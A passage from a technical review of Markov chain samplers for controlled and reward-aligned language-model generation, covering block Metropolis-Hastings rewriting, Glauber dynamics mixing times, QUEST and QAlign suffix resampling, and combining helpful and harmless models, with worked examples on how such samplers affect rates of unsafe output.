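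Results on other tasks were mixed. When revising stories to change how much agency characters have, the best version reached the intended level in 89% of cases, compared with 85% for a specialised system. Attempts to make informal text formal succeeded only 19% to 23% of the time, though the baselines' success rates were below 8%. On topic control, the chain used fewer topic words than FUDGE, a method that scores partial text, but human judges preferred the chain's fluency 63.5% of the time. The chain took 8 seconds to generate 20 tokens, while FUDGE took 0.4 seconds.

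Mireshghallah and colleagues cite preventing toxic text as one motivation, but they ran no toxicity experiment. They measured fluency, similarity and attribute accuracy, and did not test whether the chain's outputs followed the target distribution.

### A barrier two words wide

*A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the barrier in the Paris example more simply, with "How are you?" and "How art thou?". Both are good English, but a chain that changes one word at a time has to pass through "How art you?" or "How are thou?" to get from one to the other.

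Suppose "How are you?" has relative weight 1 under the target and "How art thou?" has weight 20, because the score favours Shakespearean English. Let each mixed sentence have weight 0.000001. At every step, the sampler picks the verb or the pronoun at random and proposes switching it between its modern and archaic forms. The proposal is symmetric, so the acceptance probability of the first edit is

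min(1, 0.000001 / 1) = 0.000001.

From a mixed sentence, the rule accepts either switch, and half of these switches return the chain to its starting sentence. Getting from "How are you?" to "How art thou?" therefore takes about two million steps on average. The target gives "How art thou?" a probability of about 95%, but the chain has only a 0.05% chance of reaching it within 1,000 steps.

A cleverer choice of single-word proposals can't remove the barrier. Multiplying the proposal probability by the acceptance probability gives

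P(y→y′) = min( q(y′|y), q(y|y′) π(y′|x)/π(y|x) ) ≤ π(y′|x)/π(y|x).

The chance of moving to a new text in one step is thus never greater than the ratio of its target probability to that of the current text. Suppose BERT proposes "art" once in a million attempts and, from "How art you?", almost always proposes "are". The acceptance ratio is then 1, so the rule accepts "art" whenever BERT proposes it, but the move still happens only once in a million attempts.

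Changing both words in one proposal, as Zhang and colleagues do, avoids the mixed sentences. However, the block proposals of Goyal and colleagues fill the hidden positions independently, so "thou" is no more likely when the other blank receives "art". A model that writes from left to right can coordinate the two words, whether it rewrites the whole text or, as in suffix resampling, only the end.

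### Rewriting the whole text

Forristal and colleagues prompted Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-following model from Google, to rewrite the current sentence in the desired style. The rewrite, which could be a different length, became the candidate. Its energy combined a style classifier's score with a measure of similarity to the original.

The rewriting model often returned its input unchanged, which slowed the chain. To compensate, the paper changed the numerator of the acceptance ratio, replacing the probability of turning the candidate back into the current text with the probability of copying the current text. Suppose the two texts have equal energy, and the model makes the rewrite with probability 0.01, reverses it with probability 0.001, and copies its input with probability 0.5. The correct ratio is 0.1, so the rule should reject nine in ten of these rewrites. The altered ratio is 50,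 so the rule accepts all of them.

This change breaks detailed balance, and the paper acknowledges that the usual guarantee no longer applies. The final step also departs from sampling, because the system ran ten chains from the same sentence and returned the lowest-energy result, much as best-of-n returns the highest-scoring one.

The energy has no fluency term because nearly everything Flan-T5-XXL generated was already fluent. Under exact sampling, the choice of proposal would not affect the distribution of outputs. Here the fluency came from the proposal, and the target did not directly reward it, so a longer and more accurate chain might well have produced less fluent English.

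The experiments covered modern and Shakespearean English and formal and informal text, but not sentiment or toxicity. The table gives the main measure, which is the average similarity to a human-written reference, with outputs that are disfluent or in the wrong style counted as zero. "Sample and rerank" draws rewrites directly from Flan-T5-XXL and keeps the one with the lowest energy.

| Task | Rewriting chain | Mix and Match | Sample and rerank |
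|---|---|---|---|
| Modern to Shakespearean | 0.286 | 0.051 | 0.245 |
| Shakespearean to modern | 0.320 | 0.151 | 0.329 |
| Informal to formal | 0.504 | 0.032 | 0.408 |
| Formal to informal | 0.382 | 0.266 | 0.385 |

Whole rewrites clearly beat single-token edits in all four directions, but their advantage over reranking is less certain. On the Shakespeare tasks, ten chains of 20 steps generated 200 rewrites per sentence, while reranking generated 10, yet the chains did no better in one direction. On the formality tasks, both methods generated 100, so the chain's lead in making text formal is the best evidence that repeated editing helped.

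In a separate test, Forristal and colleagues measured how close each chain came to its target. The target was the output distribution of LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, when prompted to paraphrase one 13-token sentence. Ordinary generation samples exactly from this target, so they could compare 1,000 exact samples with 100 from each chain. The mean energy was closer to the exact value after 10 rewrites than after 130 single-token edits.

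That is evidence that whole rewrites are faster, at least when counting calls to the target model and not to the much larger proposal model. But two distributions can have the same energies and contain different text, and 100 samples are again too few to reveal rare outputs.

### How long single-token updates take

Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied the uncorrected chain in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*. Each step hides a random position and redraws its token from the masked model's prediction, with no acceptance rule. A temperature τ divides the model's scores before they become probabilities, so a higher τ makes unlikely tokens more common. The chain converges to a unique distribution, but that distribution wasn't chosen in advance and has no known formula.

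The first experiment tested whether the inconsistency in the two-token example occurs in real models. Changing two words in either order leads to the same sentence, so under a joint distribution both orders must imply the same total change in log-probability. Across five masked models, with 300 tests each, the two orders differed by an average of 0.64 to 0.80 nats, so the implied odds typically differed by a factor of about two. The difference was zero for GPT-2, which writes from left to right and so defines a joint distribution.

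Their fast-mixing theorem depends on how strongly tokens influence one another. Let c_ij be the largest change, in total variation distance, that altering token j can make to the prediction at position i. Let α be the largest total of these influences on any one position. If α is below 1, a text of n tokens is within total variation distance ε of the limiting distribution after at most

n/(1 − α) × (log n + log(1/ε)) steps.

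We can see why by running two copies of the chain from different texts, updating the same position in both, and making the new tokens agree as often as possible. If the copies disagree at each position with probability at most d, they disagree at a just-updated position with probability at most αd. Since α is below 1, updates remove disagreement faster than they spread it. Every position needs an update, and it takes about n log n steps to cover all n positions when they are chosen at random.

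The condition is hard to meet for real text. On a 14-token sentence, the estimate of α was 1.04 at τ = 10 and 0.94 at τ = 11, and both are lower bounds. At τ = 10 the model writes strings of unrelated word fragments. The theorem therefore does not apply to ordinary text at τ = 1.

A second theorem gives a lower bound on the mixing time. Suppose leaving some group of texts always means replacing the model's top choice with a token that scores at least Δ lower. With a vocabulary of size V and temperature τ, the chance of leaving in one step is at most V exp(−Δ/τ). If the group has at most half the probability under the limiting distribution, the mixing time is at least exp(Δ/τ)/(4V). This bound grows exponentially in 1/τ as the temperature falls.

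Sana and colleagues found 17 such traps in 30 runs of 10,000 steps with BERT at τ = 1. The traps lasted 671 steps on average. The longest, a string of 15 periods, lasted 4,950 steps. Goyal and colleagues had earlier found suspiciously low energy for the same kind of text. The theorem's lower bound for this longest trap is 0.014 steps, which is correct but far too low to predict how long the trap lasted. Only 4 of the 17 traps met the theorem's conditions.

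One experiment used pairs of chains on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to find the temperature at which mixing changes from slow to fast. Each pair started from two unrelated passages, and the experiment measured how many steps the two texts took to become identical. At low temperatures, they did not become identical within 10,000 steps. They began to do so quickly at a temperature τ of about 1.5 to 2, and longer texts needed higher temperatures.

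The evidence for n log n growth on BERT comes from semantic drift, a weaker measure. A separate model converts each text into a vector, and drift is one minus the cosine similarity between the current and starting texts' vectors. At τ = 1.4, the median time for drift to reach 1 closely fitted a constant times n log n.

Drift shows that a chain has left its starting point, which is necessary for mixing but far from sufficient. A chain that starts from a passage about rabies and gets stuck on a row of periods has drifted a long way but is not mixing. Text also drifts quickly when it turns into nonsense. Sana and colleagues suspect that BERT mixes faster than their theorem predicts because the chain soon leaves coherent text, where tokens constrain each other most.

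Their experiments on political text show how this affects uncommon content. They started 50 BERT chains from texts on health, sport, science, food and technology. Over 10,000 steps, 46 chains scored above a uniform-guess baseline for politics at some point, but most were no longer above it at the end. The ten chains started from food texts had an average final politics score of 0.174, and two of them contributed about four-fifths of it. An estimate of how often such a chain produces unsafe text could depend just as heavily on one or two runs.

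Pairs of chains that meet give firmer evidence than drift, because the probability that a pair has not yet met is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two chains' distributions. This bound applies only to the starting texts tested, and showing that the distance is below a millionth would take about three million pairs, all of which meet.

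## QUEST and QAlign: regenerating the end of a response

Forristal and colleagues used a chain that rewrote the whole response at each step. Some moves were easy to make but hard to reverse, and they gave up detailed balance to keep the chain from getting stuck. Suffix resampling keeps the start of a response and has the base model regenerate the rest. This solves the problem because the probabilities of proposing the move and its reverse are already factors in the target, so they cancel in the acceptance ratio.

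### The acceptance formula

Let |y| be the number of tokens in response y, counting the marker that ends it. The sampler picks each position from 1 to |y| with probability 1/|y|. It keeps the tokens before that position, h, and replaces the old ending e with a new ending e′ from the base model. It therefore proposes this move with probability

(1/|y|) × p(e′|x, h).

From the new response y′, the same cut leads back to y with probability (1/|y′|) × p(e|x, h). Both responses begin with h, so the probability of h drops out of the ratio of their target probabilities:

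π(y′|x) / π(y|x) = exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) × p(e′|x, h) / p(e|x, h).

To get the acceptance ratio R, we multiply this by the probability of proposing the return move and divide by that of the forward move. The base model's probabilities for the two endings cancel, which leaves

acceptance probability = min(1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) × |y|/|y′|).

More than one cut can connect two responses that share their opening tokens. The acceptance rule makes the probability flow between them equal in both directions for each cut, so the total flow is equal too.

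Suppose the current response has 120 tokens and a reward of 1.0, and β is 0.5. The sampler cuts after token 80, and the base model writes 70 new tokens, giving a response of 150 tokens with a reward of 0.7. If the base model gives the old ending a probability of 10⁻⁴⁵ and the new one 10⁻⁶⁰, the target ratio contains a factor of 10⁻¹⁵, which cancels with a factor of 10¹⁵ in the proposal ratio. The probability of accepting the new response is therefore exp(−0.6) × 120/150, or about 0.44.

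The length ratio corrects for any given position being more likely to be chosen as the cut point in a short response than in a long one. Without it, the sampler draws from the target multiplied by the response length |y|, so a 400-token harmful answer would have ten times the correct odds relative to a 40-token refusal.

*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) avoids the length-ratio correction by drawing the cut from a fixed range of positions, regardless of the current response's length. A cut beyond the end leaves the response unchanged and needs no call to the model. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also tried favouring cuts where the model is uncertain. In that case, the ratio of the two cut probabilities replaces the length ratio.

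The token probabilities cancel, so the sampler needs only new endings and their rewards. In principle, it can run on a closed model through an API if the API can continue a response from an exact prefix.

### Changing the temperature or truncating the model

The cancellation requires the endings to be sampled from the same p that appears in the target. If they come from another distribution g, such as the base model at a lower temperature, and the formula stays the same, the algebra above still works with g in place of p. The chain then converges to g times s, though the acceptance rate and the rewards may look normal.

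When a model chooses between one safe and one unsafe opening token, sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the odds. If the unsafe token has odds of 1 to 99, they fall to 1 to 9,801. On a hostile prompt where its odds are 99 to 1, they rise to 9,801 to 1. Lowering the temperature therefore makes unsafe text less likely where it is already unusual and more likely where it is common. Truncation with a top-p setting of 0.9 goes further, removing the unsafe token in the first case and the safe token in the second.

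To keep the original target, the sampler has to multiply the acceptance ratio by

[p(e′|x, h) / g(e′|x, h)] × [g(e|x, h) / p(e|x, h)].

This requires both sets of token probabilities, which many APIs don't provide. Faria and Smith point out this drawback and ran their experiments at temperature 1.

This mistake is easy to make. A third-party implementation of QAlign, llm-samplers' *Source code for llm_samplers.qalign*, has a separate setting for the proposal temperature but accepts or rejects proposals based on rewards alone. This is harmless at the default temperature of 1, but at any other value the user samples from a different target without any warning. The code also chooses the cut point from the whole text, including the prompt, so a proposal can overwrite part of the user's question.

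Changing the temperature is legitimate if the developer means to change the target. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) deliberately adjusts the base model's temperature as one of several weights it calibrates to reduce reward hacking, in which a response gets a high reward without being good.

### QUEST on machine translation

Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced suffix resampling with an acceptance step in *Quest* to produce varied, high-quality translations. They used two models, Tower-7B and Alma-7B, to translate between English and German and between English and Russian. The reward was CometKiwi-XL, a model that predicts how people would rate a translation. Each chain ran for 128 steps, with endings drawn at temperature 0.8.

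The results were scored with a different quality model, xComet-XL. QUEST gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than ordinary sampling in six of eight combinations of model and language direction. Scores rose by up to 2 points when translating between English and Russian. Ordinary sampling did better from German to English, even though QUEST scored higher on CometKiwi-XL in every setting.

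The main target in these experiments was exp(r/β), without the base model's probability. Token probabilities then don't cancel, so the sampler needs access to them. A deeper problem is that nonsense can make up most of this target's probability. Faria and colleagues clamped the scores to avoid numerical overflow, so even a random string of tokens has some weight. In their toy test, the clamps limited scores to between 0.01 and 0.99, which at β = 1 gives the best text at most 9,801 times the weight of the worst. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ strings of 50 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense.

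If the main experiments used similar clamps, exact sampling at β = 1, the highest value tried, would almost always return gibberish. The chains returned translations because every proposal came from a translation model and 128 steps were too few to move far from that model's usual output. As with the rewriting chain, a more accurate sampler might have produced worse text.

Multiplying by the base model's probability removes this problem and gives the target π. Faria and colleagues tested this version in an appendix and found similar quality and slightly less variety.

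The toy test is their only direct check against a known answer. The small model GPT-2 wrote summaries of Reddit posts, and the reward depended only on the summary's length. QUEST matched the correct distribution of rewards more closely than ordinary sampling and a resampling method did. That is encouraging for common outputs, but a reward this simple has none of the barriers that a safety score might create.

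They also acknowledged that mixing slows once the chain reaches good text, because it then accepts only minor changes. Many accepted samples were repeats, since the model often regenerates the same last few words. A chain generates about half as many tokens as the same number of independent samples, because each step keeps, on average, half of the previous response. But it has to generate the responses one after another and score each one. On one GPU, 2,000 source texts took six hours, compared with one hour for ordinary sampling.

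### QAlign's experiments

Faria and Smith's QAlign applies the same proposal to π itself, with a reward model trained on preferences. In the first experiment, Faria and Smith used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model and trained a reward model for mathematics on pairs of the base model's solutions, chosen using the correct answers. They then sampled up to 4,096 solutions per problem, with β = 1, on grade-school problems from GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, which alters details such as the numbers in those problems.

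They compared QAlign with best-of-n, majority voting and weighted voting, which all use independent samples. Majority voting returns the most common final answer and uses no reward model. Weighted voting weights each response's vote in proportion to exp(r/β).

On GSM8K, best-of-n was ahead for a while, but its error rate then rose as larger samples included more responses that the reward model overrated. Majority voting's error rate levelled off early, while QAlign's kept falling. On GSM-Symbolic, where the reward model was less reliable, QAlign needed a large budget just to match majority voting.

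The second experiment used more general models. The language model was Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained to follow instructions but not trained on preferences, and the reward model was the matching Tülu 3 one. The experiment also included a version of the same language model trained on 271,000 preference pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. QAlign used β = 0.5. The table gives accuracy in percent with 1,024 samples per question. The benchmarks cover harder mathematics (MATH500), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

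| Benchmark | QAlign | Best-of-n | Majority voting | Weighted voting | DPO model with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 58.0 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 87.8 | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.5 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 62.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 75.4 | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 76.2 |
| Average | 67.1 | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 65.6 |

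QAlign beat every other method that used the same base model on every benchmark, but its lead of nearly 14 points over best-of-n overstates what the chain contributes. Majority voting, which uses no reward model, also beat best-of-n by about 9 points. Best-of-n would have scored higher with a smaller n, because its performance starts to decline well before the budget of 1,024 used in the comparison.

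QAlign's advantage over the DPO model is narrow. The DPO model was level or slightly ahead on GSM8K, MMLU-Redux and IFEval, and without TruthfulQA, QAlign's average lead shrinks from 1.5 points to about 0.3. The result is still impressive for a method that trains no weights, although QAlign has to repeat its extra computation for every question, while DPO needs training only once.

In the experiments, accuracy keeps improving with more steps where best-of-n gets worse. This does not show that the chain reaches π, because no experiment compared its samples with known samples from π. Faria and Smith write in the abstract on the NeurIPS 2025 listing that QAlign "converges to sampling from the optimal aligned distribution", but this claim rests on the general limit theorem.

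The table contains some evidence against convergence. Weighted voting and QAlign estimate the same average over π, so they should make the same choice in the limit of many samples. On IFEval, however, weighted voting scored 49.5 and QAlign scored 75.4. If both used the same β, at least one was still far from that limit after 1,024 samples. Weighted voting may well be farther from it, since a few high-reward responses can dominate its weights, but the scores alone don't show this.

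None of the benchmarks measures how often a model produces unsafe text. TruthfulQA comes closest, and there the model picked from multiple-choice answers.

### What a 50% acceptance rate measures

Faria and Smith tuned β on 128 samples from GSM8K's training data until the chain accepted about half its proposals. This acceptance rate doesn't guarantee good mixing, contrary to their claim that it "ensures the chain mixes well and avoids getting stuck in a single mode". The rate is calculated only from candidates that the proposal generated, so it can't be used to detect a region that none of them reached. On the hostile prompt in the two-group example, the chain accepted nearly every candidate and still almost never found safe text.

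Suffix resampling makes the acceptance rate even less informative. A uniform cut rarely replaces the opening of a response, so the chain can accept half its proposals while changing only the closing sentences. Some accepted proposals change nothing. The average may also combine prompts where the chain accepts almost everything with others where it is stuck. Faria and Smith tuned β only on grade-school mathematics, then used the same value for all five benchmarks.

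Adjusting β also changes the target. A very large β makes nearly every proposal acceptable because the reward hardly matters, and the chain then samples from the base model. To see what a 50% rate implies, suppose that the rewards of base-model responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that each proposal is a complete new response. Once the chain has converged, its average acceptance rate is

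2Φ(−σ / (β√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The rate is 50% when β is about 1.05σ. Using Faria and Smith's formula for the target's mean reward, which is σ²/β above the base model's, the gain is about 0.95σ. Best-of-n achieves a similar gain with three or four samples.

Such a target barely suppresses the tail. It reduces the odds of a response with a reward three standard deviations below average, relative to an average response, by a factor of only about 17. Reducing those odds by a factor of a million would take a β of about 0.22σ, and the acceptance rate would fall to about 0.1%. Suffix proposals usually change the reward less than complete new responses do, so they allow a somewhat smaller β at the same acceptance rate. Even so, a developer who tunes β for a workable acceptance rate is setting the penalty on unsafe text according to sampling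 efficiency.

A levelling-off in accuracy is also weak evidence of convergence. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) runs a chain with independent proposals on a diffusion language model, which fills in text in an order other than left to right. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, single-attempt accuracy was 9.5% with one step, 11.4% with seven and 11.0% with fifteen, and the chain accepted 97% to 99% of proposals. The paper takes both results as signs of fast convergence. But the whole gain is about half a problem, and if a chain never found an important region, its accuracy would also level off and it would still accept almost every proposal.

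### Choosing an answer from the samples

QAlign chooses its output by comparing the responses in its chain, rather than returning the last one. For questions with a definite answer, it takes a majority vote. For open-ended text, it uses a rule known as minimum Bayes risk, returning the response with the highest average similarity to all the others, as measured by ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. The returned text is therefore not a draw from π, even if every sample is.

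This choice can change the rate of unsafe text in either direction. Suppose each sample either refuses a request or complies with it, and the method returns the majority choice. With enough samples, the user almost always sees a refusal if the probability of compliance under π is 40%, and almost always sees compliance if it is 60%. Voting filters out behaviour that is rare on a given prompt, which helps with ordinary prompts, but it makes an unsafe output almost certain when a modest majority of samples are unsafe. To estimate the risk of such a system, a developer has to know how often unsafe samples win the vote, which the tail probability π(U) doesn't give.

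For longer text, word overlap is a poor measure of safety. Two sets of medical instructions that differ only in a dose are almost identical under ROUGE-1, so the dangerous version might be selected by chance.

Keeping only accepted samples would distort the vote further, because a correct average counts a response again for every step the chain stays on it. QUEST's published algorithm stores a response only when the chain accepts it, so it drops these repeats. Faria and Smith likewise write that QAlign returns the accepted samples, although their voting formula covers every state of the chain. If the chain stays on one response for ten steps on average and on another for only one, dropping the repeats gives the first a tenth of its proper weight relative to the second.

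### Samplers from 2026

*Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) later applied suffix resampling to models that answer questions about images. The method raises the model's probability for the whole response to the fourth power. It also penalises uncertainty, lowers the probability of tokens that the model would give a higher probability without the image, and adds a term that rewards length but discounts repetition. On five benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 52.0% to 54.6%.

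Accuracy generally rose with more steps. On MathVista, it rose from 70.5% with no steps to 73.2% with ten. On MMStar, it rose from 61.8% with no steps to 64.2% with eight, and was 64.0% with ten. The sampler generated 22 to 24 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding, counting each token twice because the model also has to process it without the image.

A less compute-intensive version used 15 to 18 times as many tokens and averaged 54.3%. It writes the answer in stages, guided by a plan retrieved from similar questions, and on harder questions resamples only the two most recent stages. After four stages, it also lowers the temperature and raises the exponent from 4 to 8 and then to 10. With these changes, the sampler no longer has one fixed target and can't revise a mistake in an early stage. Neither version includes a test of convergence. Long responses make convergence harder, and *Reasoning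 with Sampling* warns that mixing time can grow exponentially.

Jiang and colleagues measured invented objects in image captions, which are closer to a safety failure than a wrong answer in mathematics is. These objects appeared in 38.8% of captions with ordinary decoding, 39.2% with the power target alone and 38.6% with the image term added. The differences are too small to suggest much benefit.

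Other work replaces the single chain with sequential Monte Carlo, which writes many partial responses in parallel, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. In *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026), this method made better use of extra computation than the chain from *Reasoning with Sampling*, which also regenerates endings. Best-of-n beat that chain too and roughly matched sequential Monte Carlo. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds estimates of future reward to sequential Monte Carlo and reports better results than both the chain and best-of-n on mathematics, programming and science questions. These comparisons measure accuracy, not closeness to a target distribution, but they weaken the practical case for long chains.

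*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does test harmlessness. It uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and sets the weight on harm from a small calibration set so that average harm stays within a limit. Best-of-n balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, and it came close to fine-tuned models. But the limit is on average harm, which a very harmful response that appears once in a million samples would hardly change.

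## Combining a helpful and a harmless model with independent proposals

Developers have to balance safety against helpfulness, and retraining a model for every balance they want to try is expensive. It is cheaper to train one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then combine their probabilities during generation. Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a Metropolis–Hastings sampler for such combinations. Like the two-group chain, it draws every candidate independently, which lets the researchers prove theorems that hold for any fixed number of candidates.

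### A weighted product of two models

Let p₁(y|x) be the probability of response y under the helpful specialist and p₂(y|x) its probability under the harmless one. A weight w between 0 and 1 sets how much helpfulness counts. The target is

π(y|x) = p₁(y|x)^w × p₂(y|x)^(1−w) / Z.

Under ideal conditions, this is the familiar reward-weighted target. Suppose each specialist exactly maximises its own reward minus the KL penalty, with the same base model p and the same β. Then p₁ is proportional to p × exp(r₁/β), and p₂ to p × exp(r₂/β). In the product, the powers of p add up to one, which leaves

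π(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) × exp((w r₁(y) + (1−w) r₂(y))/β).

Changing w therefore gives the target for a new mixture of rewards without any training.

Real specialists only approximate their ideals, and the product can greatly magnify small errors. Kurennoy and colleagues prove this with a family of examples, each with three possible responses. The table shows one example, with w = 1/2.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
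|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal helpful model | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Ideal harmless model | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.000001 |
| Product of the ideal models | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.000005 |
| Actual helpful model | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Actual harmless model | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Product of the actual models | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

Each actual model is within 0.1 nats of its ideal and produces response C only 1% of the time. But every other response has near-zero probability under at least one of the models, so their product returns C 83% of the time. If C is unsafe, two models that are each safe 99% of the time combine into one that is mostly unsafe. A better sampler would not fix this, because it would only match the product more closely. The example is contrived, but testing each model separately would not reveal the problem.

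### Why multiplying next-token probabilities misses the target

The usual way to combine models is to multiply their next-token probabilities, rescale the products to add up to one, draw a token and repeat. Kurennoy and colleagues call this local product decoding. Like other token-by-token adjustments, it ignores what can follow each token.

They illustrate the error with two-token responses and equal weights. Both models choose 0 as the first token with probability 3/8 and 1 with probability 5/8. After a 0, both give each second token probability 1/2. After a 1, one model gives probability 0.9 to one second token, and the other model gives 0.9 to the alternative.

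The local decoder chooses 1 as the first token with probability 5/8, because both models give it that probability. In the target, the models' disagreement about the second token lowers the probability of that branch. Each of the two responses starting with 1 has a second-token factor of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so the factors add up to 0.6, compared with 1 in the other branch. Since 5/8 × 0.6 = 3/8 × 1, the target gives each branch probability 1/2.

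The decoder already computes what it needs to correct this. At each position it divides by a normaliser,

z(h) = Σ p₁(v|x, h)^w × p₂(v|x, h)^(1−w), summed over all next tokens v.

The normaliser is 1 when the models agree exactly and smaller when they disagree. Let ρ(y) be the product of the normalisers along a response, and q(y|x) the local decoder's probability of that response. The decoder has divided the product of the models' probabilities by ρ(y), so multiplying by ρ(y) restores it:

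π(y|x) = q(y|x) ρ(y) / Z.

The target distribution has the same form as p times s, with the local decoder as the base model and agreement between the specialists as the score, so no separate reward model is needed. The chain draws a response y′ from the decoder and accepts it with probability min(1, ρ(y′)/ρ(y)).

In the example, ρ is 1 where the models agree and 0.6 where they disagree. A chain in the disagreement branch stays there if the next candidate also starts with 1, which has probability 5/8. A chain in the agreement branch leaves with probability 5/8 × 0.6 = 3/8. After one update, the probability of the disagreement branch is

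5/8 × 5/8 + 3/8 × 3/8 = 17/32.

The error has fallen from 1/8 to 1/32, and each further update divides it by four again.

Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues introduced this construction in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) to correct the distortion from common truncation methods such as top-k, which keeps only the k most likely tokens. In most of their tests on the Pythia language models, the corrected versions performed worse than ordinary local decoding.

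### Metropolis–Hastings against importance resampling

Importance resampling is a simpler way to use the same weights. It draws M candidates and returns one with probability proportional to its weight. When the weight is exp(r/β), this is a soft form of best-of-n.

Suppose the decoder has produced one response from each branch of the example. Resampling selects the response from the agreement branch with probability 1/1.6 = 0.625, while the chain selects it with probability 0.7, averaged over the two possible orders. Over all possible pairs of candidates, resampling therefore returns the disagreement branch 56.6% of the time and the chain 53.1%, which is closer to the target's 50%.

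Kurennoy and colleagues prove that this ordering always holds. They measure error by f-divergences, a family defined by

D_f(μ‖π) = Σ π(y) f(μ(y)/π(y)), summed over all responses y,

where f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = t ln t gives the KL divergence of μ from π, f(t) = −ln t gives the KL divergence in the other direction, and f(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives total variation distance. For every such f and every M, the chain's output is at least as close to the target as that of resampling with M candidates. For total variation and both KL divergences, it is strictly closer whenever M is at least 2 and the proposal differs from the target.

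The proof gives each candidate a random number v, uniform between 0 and 1, and uses the same numbers for both methods. The chain's output has the same distribution as the candidate with the smallest v/ρ, and resampling's has the same distribution as the candidate with the smallest −ln(1 − v)/ρ. Because −ln(1 − v) grows faster than v, a large v counts against a candidate more under resampling. When the two methods select different candidates, the chain's has the larger v and so must have the higher weight. Resampling therefore returns more low-weight text than the chain, which already returns too much of it. Because f is convex, this gives resampling the larger divergence.

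The argument assumes only that the candidates are independent and the weights are positive, so it also applies to a base model reweighted by exp(r/β).

On the ordinary prompt from the two-group example, the target distribution produces an unsafe output about 10.1 times in a million. With three candidates, the chain produces one 11.1 times in a million and resampling 16.3 times. With 17 candidates, the chain's rate is negligibly above the target's, while resampling's is still about 6% above it. Resampling's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M, while the chain's shrinks geometrically.

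The chain's advantage over resampling is even greater when the specialists are nearly identical. For a fixed response length, the local decoder's KL divergence from the target is proportional to δ⁴, where δ measures how far apart the specialists are. Resampling reduces this divergence to about δ⁴/M², while the chain reduces it to the order of δ^(4M).

The theorem compares whole distributions, so it does not guarantee that the chain is safer. If a score mistakenly gives its highest values to harmful text, the chain returns that text at least as often as resampling does. The theorem also does not rule out other methods doing better in particular cases. But if a rule uses only the candidates' weights and does better than the chain on one problem, measured by total variation or KL divergence, it must do worse on another.

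### Low-weight text at every finite budget

The formula for H_M in the two-group example implied that an unfinished chain returns too much low-scored text. Kurennoy and colleagues explain why with an equivalent description, in which running the chain with M candidates means drawing a random ceiling and then sampling exactly from the part of the target with weights at or below it. The ceiling is the largest value of ρ/v among the candidates, so it tends to rise as M grows.

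In the four-response example, the ceiling falls below 1 with probability (1/4)^M. When it does, only the disagreement branch remains. Otherwise, the sample comes from the full target. The probability of the disagreement branch is therefore

1/2 + 1/2 × (1/4)^M,

which gives 5/8 for one candidate and 17/32 for two.

A ceiling removes the highest-weight text first. For any weight cutoff with some text on each side, the chain therefore returns text below the cutoff more often than the target does, however large M is. This error reduced safety in the hostile prompt example and improved it in the mistaken score example. When unsafe text appears at both ends of the weight scale, the error can either raise or lower the rate of unsafe outputs.

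For the product target, a low weight means that the helpful and harmless models disagree strongly. They probably disagree most about risky requests, so the excess may well fall on the text that matters most for safety.

These results assume that M is fixed in advance. Stopping as soon as a candidate scores well changes the distribution. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the proposal, with weights 1/2 and 1. The target gives the higher-weight response probability 2/3, and a chain with two candidates returns it with probability 5/8. Stopping whenever the first candidate is the higher-weight response raises this to 3/4, which doubles the error.

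### How many candidates a long response needs

No selection rule can return text that the proposal never generated. If the proposal produces a set of responses A with probability q(A), then any rule that returns one of M candidates returns text from A with a probability between

q(A)^M and 1 − (1 − q(A))^M.

The upper limit is at most M × q(A), so the mistaken score in the worked example did little harm in short runs. Short runs failed on the hostile prompt because of the lower limit.

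For long responses, the same limit makes the whole target distribution hard to approximate. Let L(y) = ln[π(y|x)/q(y|x)], where π is the target and q is the proposal. The average of L(y) over responses drawn from the target is the KL divergence from target to proposal. With M candidates, the sampler returns any given response y with probability at most M × q(y|x). If L(y) is well above ln M, this bound is only a small fraction of π(y|x).

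The critical-budget theorem makes this precise for a series of problems in which the spread S of L grows, as it can when responses get longer. Suppose L has centre d, and M grows so that ln M = d + bS for a fixed number b. The smallest total variation distance that any selection rule can achieve, even one that knows every probability exactly, then tends to the share of the target where L exceeds d + bS. The chain and resampling both attain this limit, so no other way of choosing among the candidates would do better asymptotically.

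In the paper's example, a response consists of many independent copies of the two-token problem. Each copy adds about 0.032 nats to the KL divergence, which multiplies the number of candidates needed by 1.033. Over 200 tokens, the exponential of the KL divergence is about 25, and over 1,000 tokens it is about 10 million. Even with that many candidates, the theorem's limiting error is 1/2. Reducing the error to 0.01 at 1,000 tokens would take trillions of candidates.

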